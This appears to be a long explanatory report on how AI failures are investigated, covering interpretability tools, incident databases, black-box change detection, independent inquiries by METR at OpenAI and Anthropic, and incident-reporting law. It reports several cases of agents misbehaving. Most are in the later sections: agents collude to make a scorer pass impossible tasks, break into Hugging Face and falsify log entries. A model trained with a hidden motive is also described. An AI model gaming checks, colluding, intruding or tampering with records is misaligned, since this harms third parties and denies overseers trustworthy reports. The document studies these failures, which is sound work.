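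The best example comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, before its release, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated this with the tool it later used on Mythos 5, which turns activations into text. In one conversation, the text mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations studied, the text named the language of the coming answer well before the model began to use it, and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

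The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. That gave them a plausible account of the whole path from the data to the failure. But they do not report training a model without those examples, so they did not confirm that the examples were the cause. A simple check for English prompts with non-English answers might also have found these examples.

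The tool can also help distinguish an innocent explanation from a worrying one. In a test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which could look like an attempt to hide something. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself beforehand, and they did not mention deception until the answer itself. A separate method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, also found that the model had relied more on its own result than on the calculator's. The model should still have mentioned the discrepancy, but it probably had not planned to deceive anyone.

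Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which cut the share of highly frustrated answers from 35% to 0.3%. They used interpretability to check whether the training had only hidden Gemma's frustration. Signs of emotion in the model's middle layers had also fallen, even when it was processing very frustrated text. In another experiment, training only the later layers did little good, which suggests that the successful training did more than censor the final wording. But when the researchers gave the retrained model a text that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated.

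Interpretability has helped less with harder cases. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic called its readings inconclusive. The company also tested the text tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated investigators without access to the training data found the motive only 12 to 15% of the time even with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

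### How readings go wrong

The text tool can invent things. While reading a short poem about a rabbit, it reported the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Its training explains how this can happen. One copy of the model, V, turns an activation h into a description, and another copy, R, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training reduces the average error:

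error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description scores well if R can use it to rebuild the activation, even if some of it is false. The finished tools captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several words. But they could check only claims about the text given to the model. An investigator needs claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

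The tool may also describe the text rather than the model. V is itself a language model, and its training began with summaries of text, so it may sometimes make a sensible guess about what a model would think in that situation. A description that someone could have written after reading only the conversation is not evidence about the model's internal state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2025 paper by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, raises this question.

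The result can also depend on which layer of the model the tool reads. For the model with the hidden motive, the motive appeared in the output of a version that read a layer near the middle. When another version read a later layer, its output included many of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

Automatic descriptions of a model's features can also fail. *DECODE* (2026) sorts these failures into three groups: the feature has no clear pattern, the description misses a pattern in the form of the text, or it misses a pattern in the context. Even a correct description may not identify a cause, because a feature can correlate with an output without producing it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that features which look important from correlations are often only partly responsible for the output, and that the most selective features are often not the most influential.

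To find out whether the tool's description identifies a cause, researchers have to change something in the model and see what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a prompt that asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. But it is evidence that a factor made a difference, and the sceptic considered such evidence insufficient without a mechanism.

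## What outsiders and incident databases can establish

Researchers need access to a model to change its activations. Most people who want to explain a failure can see only the model's answers and what its developer has published. Some collect reports of failures in public databases. Others send a model the same questions at intervals and look for changes.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The paper also mentions the AIAAIC repository, which uses other methods to index similar public reports and has "incidents and controversies" in its full name.

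The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
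| Where entries come from | Public submissions and editors' own searches, mostly of news reports | Software that groups news articles about the same event |
| Size in late 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards |
| Who assigns the labels | People for some fields, a language model for others | AI |
| Information about causes | Technical causes for a minority of incidents | Harm, industry, people affected and the system's task, but no technical cause |

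Much of the difference in size probably comes from the definitions. On December 2, 2026, the OECD's monitor added a hazard entry for Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. Nobody can investigate the cause of a failure that hasn't happened, so a large part of this collection is useless for finding causes.

### How coders assign a cause

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the AI Incident Database's system for classifying technical causes, which was designed for cases where outsiders seldom know the exact cause. It classifies incidents by the AI system's goal, such as translation; the methods behind it, such as a particular type of neural network; and the technical failures that led to the harm.

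A coder starts with the goal, which is usually clear from the news. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses their labels, along with expert knowledge, to infer the likely methods. Finally, the coder uses the goal, the methods and the earlier incidents to infer the likely failures. Each label comes with the passage that supports it and is marked "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does.

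Recording confidence separately is sensible, but basing labels on earlier cases makes the counts less reliable. Suppose a coder marks biased training data as a potential cause of one translation failure. The next coder, working from news reports with no technical details, looks up that case and applies the same label. After ten such cases, biased training data looks like a recurring cause, although all ten labels depend on one guess.

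In the first batch, Pittaras and McGregor coded 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database, with an average of 3.78 failures each. They marked just over half of their labels as only "potential". By 2024, 188 incidents had been coded, about a quarter of the database. The database has more than doubled since then, so the share is probably lower now unless coders have kept pace.

The five most common "known" failures on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page in 2026 were generalisation failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and misinformation generation hazard (36). These categories are much broader than the causes in a postmortem. "Generalisation failure" means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from, which could describe a failure of Grok, GPT-4o or a self-driving car. "Misinformation generation hazard"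 is closer to a description of the harm than of its cause. Only 18 of the coded incidents had "chatbot" as a known goal.

It is also unclear how often two coders would choose the same cause. Pittaras and McGregor left minimum levels of agreement on causes to later versions of their classification. For a separate classification of harms, two people code every incident independently and others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced coders' disagreements about harms but did not eliminate them, and they give no figure.

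Such a figure would need careful reading, because coders also agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply the label "generalisation failure" to a third of incidents. If they chose at random, they would still agree 56% of the time (⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅔). Agreement of 75% would give a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

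### From news reports to a cause: Google's image generator

Incident 645 in the AI Incident Database concerns the pictures that led Google to suspend Gemini's images of people in February 2024. The incident's title includes a cause, "Sociotechnical Training Failures". Among its 35 reports, The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) suggests that the pictures were "possibly" an overcorrection for racial bias in AI. Another report in the database suggests that Google could change Gemini's system instructions to stop it from adding diversity to historical scenes, and quotes a Google employee who promised to "further tune" the system.

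The title implies a fault in training, while the second report assumes a fault in the instructions. Someone classifying the incident could confidently record the system's goal as image generation but could not choose between these causes, because Google never said what it had tuned.

The label "potential" doesn't solve this problem, because it means that a cause is probable. If the two explanations exclude each other, they can't both be more likely than not. The coder would need a label for cases where one of the two is the cause but nobody outside Google can tell which.

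OECD's *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024), an entry on the same episode, combines the pictures with written answers in which Gemini compared Musk with Hitler and declined to condemn paedophilia. A fault in how Gemini drew people cannot explain what it wrote, so the entry probably covers failures with at least two causes. The AI-written explanation attached to it describes the image generator as malfunctioning, which is an accurate description of the result but does not help identify the cause.

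### Why counting causes misleads

Another set of labels in the AI Incident Database records whether AI or people are "presented as the main cause" of the harm. A language model assigned the labels, and the database's *MIT* page gives the totals for 988 incidents: AI in 699, people in 281, and something else or unclear in 8. Either AI or people would be a defensible label for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, since the model wrote the posts and xAI's engineers had restored the old instructions.

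*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by contrast, analysed 499 incidents and attributed most of them to how people used the systems. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the incidents and definitions differ, but a reader could cite one to blame the technology and the other to blame its users. The software that classifies incidents also makes mistakes, as the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* acknowledges.

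Even if every label were correct, the labels would describe only the failures that reach the database. Suppose chatbots have 100 serious failures in a year, 20 caused by faulty instructions and 80 by training. Faulty instructions are easier to find and explain, so suppose the press reports 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, each with its cause. A database built from those reports would contain 12 failures from instructions and 8 from training. A reader who counted them would conclude that instructions cause most serious failures, although they cause only 20%.

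Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), an editor of the AI Incident Database, reports that the database added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Editors added some of these while working through older reports, so a cluster may reflect where an editor was looking.

A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of conversations people had with a model, which usually only the developer knows. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, while AI use was also growing. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's data is rising but their share of all AI news events has stayed stable. That share corrects for growth in AI news, but not for growth in AI use.

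Repetition can make a cause look better established than it is. If 35 articles repeat one company's statement, they are no better evidence of the cause than the statement itself, so a coder would be wrong to mark the cause as "known" just because many reputable outlets report it.

Sometimes even the people affected by an incident can establish little about it. In AI Incident Database entry 1828, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how AI agents tried to exploit its website in late October 2026 during another company's safety tests. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident databases also lack the activity logs and reasoning text that could settle such questions.

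Paeth and colleagues go further and argue that it may be impossible to establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. This fairly describes the limits of what a database editor can learn from news reports, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule, because developers can sometimes rerun a failure with one thing changed.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Outsiders can get better evidence by testing a model themselves. In an early and much-discussed attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. OpenAI offered both versions openly, so it was already clear that the models had changed, and the study tested how.

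| Task for GPT-4 | Success in March | Success in June | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | Average length fell from 638 characters to 4 |
| Count the "happy" numbers in a range (a property of their digits) | 83.6% | 35.2% | Average length fell from 2,164 characters to 10 |
| Write code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | The June version put formatting marks around the code |
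| The same code without the marks | 52% | 70% | None |
| Answer yes or no in the requested format | 99.5% | 0.5% | The June version used a capital letter |

Critics objected that the study confused a change of style with a loss of ability, and the last three rows support them. Once the extra marks were removed, the June model's code was no worse than the earlier model's, and perhaps better. With only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% could be luck, but the fall from 52% to 10% is too large to be explained that way.

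The result on prime numbers is harder to interpret. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June, because the model skipped the steps and nearly always answered that the number was not prime. It gave that answer for 98.7% of the numbers according to the study's breakdown, although the paper gives the total as 99.7%. Half the numbers were prime, so the June model was correct on 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the other numbers. Its overall accuracy therefore depended mainly on the share of primes in the test.

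To find out whether GPT-4 had lost the ability, someone would have had to get the June version to write out its steps in another way and then mark the answers. The distinction hardly mattered to a programmer whose software depended on the old behaviour, because the software broke either way. Chen and colleagues were right to recommend regular checks.

GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey in June than it had in March. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of them in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the change was not random variation.

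Their explanation was that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. This connects several results under a broader description of the behaviour, but it does not identify what OpenAI did to the model. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions daily and monthly, explicitly did not address why the answers changed.

### The "lazy" GPT-4

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or leaving parts of a program for them to finish. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended the change. Some users proposed that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. ChatGPT's system prompt included the date, so the month could have affected the model's answers.

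Outsiders could easily test this theory because anyone using the programming interface could choose the date in the prompt. The developer Rob Lynch reported slightly shorter answers with a December date than with a May date. The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the test with a smaller sample of answers and found no significant difference.

The two results are compatible. If December answers are 5% shorter on average, and individual lengths have a standard deviation of 15% of the average, a test with 80 answers for each date would miss the difference about 44% of the time. But a 5% difference would hardly explain complaints about unfinished programs, and even a reliable difference between May and December would not show that holidays were the reason. A test of all twelve months would have been more informative, since the theory predicts a particular pattern.

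### Detecting a silent change

More recent work has the narrower aim of detecting whether a company has changed a model without telling its users. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard statistical test to compare text samples from different dates, and can detect hidden instructions as well as a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers models with public weights, which a tester can run to check whether a company that claims to offer the genuine model is using a cheaper, compressed version instead.

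Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that some services return with each token. They sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They then compared one day's averages with the next day's:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability on day 1 − mean log-probability on day 2|

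An S of 1 means that the probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and far outside its usual range for that service. In laboratory tests without this strict threshold, the method could often detect a single step of extra training.

Researchers followed 189 endpoints (addresses through which programs reach a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about changes they had suspected earlier, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The method can detect when an endpoint changes but cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or software.

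Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the answers. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. The chance of each token depends on its score z and the temperature T:

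probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens

If an update raises the score of one of two tied tokens by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need more than 600,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%. A few answers are then enough, because a prompt that used to produce two different replies now almost always produces the same one.

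With this method, the researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one to a cause because the provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Two others may have been similar replacements. Across both studies, outsiders detected 45 likely changes and confirmed the cause of only one, using the provider's announcement.

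These tests also cover only the service that the tester uses. Both papers mention Grok's failures on X as a reason to monitor models, but xAI said that the July 2025 fault was confined to its bot on X. If so, a test of Grok's programming interface would have missed it. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 24 independent test requests would have had only about a one in six chance of including a misrouted one.

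### When outsiders can find the cause

Well-designed tests can show that a model's behaviour changed, roughly when, and for which users or services. Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code did this for one developer's work. An outsider usually can't show why the behaviour changed without being able to alter the suspected cause.

Developers sometimes make it possible for outsiders to test a suspected cause. The New York Times could compare Grok's political answers under different prompts because xAI had published the prompts, and anyone can run Codex without its instruction about goblins. When the suspected cause is in the weights, publishing the model helps but may not be enough. Soligo and colleagues had Gemma's weights but no details of its training, so they could trace its despairing responses only to a stage of training.

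## Who investigates, and with what records and access

Outsiders get a model's weights or training records only if its developer chooses to share them, so the developer is usually the only one who can investigate a failure fully. It also has a stake in the answer, because a fault in training may affect every model it sells, whereas a bad line in a system prompt is easy to delete and affects one product. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic in October 2026 as under pressure to assure investors that safety problems would not disrupt its plan to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion.

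A developer can favor a convenient explanation without lying. Suppose half of all failures come from instructions and half from training. A company identifies every instruction fault correctly, but it also blames instructions for 40% of the training faults because it stops looking once it finds a suspicious line. Out of 100 failures, it will blame instructions for 70 and be right about 50 of them, or 71%. Whenever it blames training, it will be right. An explanation therefore deserves more trust when the company would rather not give it. This is a reason to trust Anthropic's September account of the Mythos 5 attack, which blamed the model's reasoning, somewhat more than the July account, which mainly blamed the test software.

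### Knowledge and speed

Developers can reply that nobody else knows their systems well enough or could act as quickly. They are largely right about the knowledge. Only Anthropic's engineers could have reduced the 2025 compiler fault to a short program, because they had the code and the chips.

Speed is a weaker defence of internal investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were the intruders. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

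Insiders also search more thoroughly when they expect someone to check. Before its July disclosure of three incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

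The developer should obviously make the first repair. Outsiders can check the explanation later, provided that the evidence still exists.

### What has to be kept

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents with AI agents into three groups. System factors are in place before a task begins and include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user. Contextual factors come with the task and include unclear requests, broken tools and web pages with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent does, in which it overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as people do.

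Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. In the Mythos 5 case, the biased reasoning was a cognitive error and the open internet connection was a contextual factor. Anthropic has not found the system factor that taught the model to reason that way.

An investigator needs different records for each group. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of every component's inputs and outputs, the versions and settings used, a log of changes for each new version, and details of what each tool did. Two more kinds of record proved valuable in 2026. OpenAI could trace its goblins because it had the scores from each reward signal, and Anthropic could fork Mythos 5's training because it had a copy of the model from midway through.

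| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The whole input, including the system prompt, stored notes and retrieved pages | Rerun a failure with one part removed |
| Tool calls and reasoning text | Restart an agent's run from the point where it went wrong |
| Model version, settings and server for each request | Compare affected requests with unaffected ones |
| Dated log of changes to training, prompts and code | Rule out changes that came too late |
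| Scores from each reward signal | See whether training favoured the fault |
| Copies of the model saved during training, and rejected candidates | Find out when the fault appeared, and fork the run |

Storing saved copies of a model costs little compared with a large training run. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. A copy from which training can resume also needs the training algorithm's running records, which might bring it to 14 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, a hundred such copies would cost $28,000 a month. Security is a better reason than cost to hesitate over keeping copies, since each one could be stolen.

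Privacy makes it difficult to keep records of conversations. In 2025 Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, but kept those that broke its rules for up to two years. Some business customers had agreements under which the company stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed, but that works only if somebody notices the problem before the logs are deleted. The audit of Claude Code dated the start of the decline to mid-February 2026, and its author complained on April 2. If the 30-day limit applied to those sessions, Anthropic had by then deleted its records of the first two weeks of the decline. The author still had copies of the sessions.

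Logs also have to be out of the model's reach. In the Hugging Face case, investigators estimated that at least 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries the agents had falsified. Those they found were small tests and easy to spot. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because agents have started to cover up evidence.

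### Making causes separable

Investigators cannot use records to separate causes that always acted together. The simplest remedy is to release one change at a time and evaluate it before releasing the next. The first two of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code came weeks apart, but the first was still in effect when the second was released.

Releasing changes one at a time, with a wait after each, can still mislead investigators. Suppose the airline in the earlier example released changes A, B and C in that order. If the damage required all three, it would appear only after C, and investigators would blame C. If either A or B alone was enough, they would blame A, and B would look harmless.

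For prompts and product code, a developer can do better by tossing a coin for each user and each change to decide whether that user gets it. Every combination then occurs, and the developer compares all the users who have a change with all those who don't. If either A or B is enough to raise bad promises from 2% to 40%, A adds 38 points for users without B and nothing for users with B, so its average effect is 19 points, and so is B's. If all three changes are needed, each matters only for the quarter of users who have the other two, so its average effect is 9.5 points. The method also works in the harder case where the damage requires either A and B together or C and D together. Each of the four then shows an average effect of about 14 points.

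A randomised mixture also needs fewer trials. By the earlier formula, detecting a drop from 70% to 67% takes about 7,500 trials in total. Three separate tests would need 22,500, while a randomised mixture can measure all three changes with roughly 7,500. However, some users get bad combinations, so a developer would want to start with a small group or with simulated conversations. Training changes are harder to test this way because each combination requires training another model.

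### Six days at OpenAI

METR published a proposal for outside investigations on July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 such incidents in a report that May.

METR wants to know what happened, including how the agent reasoned, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances. On the cause, it wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repair would address that. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also retrain the model without the suspected data. METR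 thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day was much narrower. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what it allowed them to do in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. They could answer seven questions, on the models involved, the models' instructions, main actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. How the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern were out of scope.

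The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

The inquiry also changed the account of why the agents attacked. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, wrote that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Restricting access to the answers would therefore not have removed this motive.

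OpenAI's own question received a plausible answer. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to try to cheat. Counting the impossible tasks among all agents and among those on the message board would show how much this mattered. If, for instance, 35% of all agents and 75% of those on the message board had impossible tasks, agents with impossible tasks would have been about 5.6 times as likely to end up there as agents with possible ones.

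The scope of the investigation let Wijk and colleagues look for causes in the design of the test but not in OpenAI's training. One researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this explanation.

Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and the limits on access support that criticism. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't replay the model's runs with one thing changed, a test Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. They had good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but much less of what caused it.

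The investigators also had too many transcripts to read themselves. Even if each were only a million tokens long, the roughly 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check.

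OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the team back twice. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. Agents chosen for signs of an attack would have been a poor guide to what the rest were doing, and the investigators then substantially revised their report.

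OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing else important to their conclusions was left out without a note. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces pressure not to write a harsh report. Wijk and colleagues knew that such a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they admit that this "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

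### The terms at Anthropic

The agreement Anthropic announced with METR on September 9 is broader. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may tell it confidential information. This could allow METR to look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms excluded.

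The eight weeks following the announcement ended on November 4. As of November 23, METR's list of updates contained no report on the Anthropic incidents. This is weak evidence that METR hadn't published one, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR published in August. The inquiry may also have lasted longer than eight weeks.

In October, Anthropic went further with a separate arrangement for assessing risks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees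 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The change is large. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement, but METR had done the review under older terms.

| METR's work | What it could use | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
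| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report alone | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Team inside Anthropic from October | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk staff can | No veto, but can require some redactions |

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

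In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

The essay predates the October terms, which address part of its complaint. An evaluator who can publish without permission can tell the public that a company has withdrawn access. But the point about authority still holds, because the company can still withdraw that access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who says that evaluators need expertise and tests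 that others can repeat, as well as access.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring an analysis of causes. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code called for a "root cause analysis" without describing how to do one. The final code is somewhat clearer, stating that the analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and any failure of safeguards. First reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and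 a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers should keep the documentation for at least five years. But the code sets no standard of evidence, so a developer could satisfy it with a list of suspected causes like OpenAI's for GPT-4o.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be useful for other AI systems too. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

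American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not name a cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours, which is too little time for a causal analysis. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits may find poor record-keeping, but they are not investigations of particular failures.

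Most of the failures that developers have explained publicly would not trigger any of these duties. A chatbot that keeps mentioning goblins or a programming tool that forgets earlier work does not injure anyone. Flattery by a chatbot might qualify in Europe if it led to a death, but someone would first have to link the death to the flattery.

### The accident-board model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate aviation accidents without an invitation. It can enter premises, inspect records, test equipment and compel witnesses to testify. After a crash, the airline has to preserve the wreckage and its records for the investigators. The EU's AI Office has some comparable powers. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. But it would use these powers to check compliance or investigate a serious risk,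 and because it can also recommend fines, companies have a reason to say as little as possible.

The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone, and its investigations do not determine blame or liability. US law keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts may use the facts its investigators gather. AI companies have no such protection for what they publish. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's statement on sycophancy, and that may make other companies' lawyers wary of publishing similar statements.

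The Board also draws on insiders' knowledge of the system. It lets the airline, the manufacturer and others contribute specialists, who work under its direction, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself. A similar arrangement would have let OpenAI's researchers explain their data to METR without letting the company choose the questions.

Board members vote on a "probable cause", a term that admits some doubt, and list contributing factors separately. This does not guarantee a deep analysis. For Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway, the Board gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues and check which runway they were on. It listed the crew's irrelevant conversation and a gap in the regulator's rules on clearance to cross runways as contributing factors. Leveson's method puts much more weight on the misleading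 chart and the missing notice. But the Board publishes the evidence with its verdict, so people who find the verdict too narrow can reanalyse the accident.

A board for AI would have to decide what counts as an accident. Unlike a crash, a model's flattery has no clear date or place, because it increases gradually and people disagree about how much is too much. The board would also be slow. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. Unless the law required the company to keep a working copy of the old model, the board would have only the transcripts to examine.
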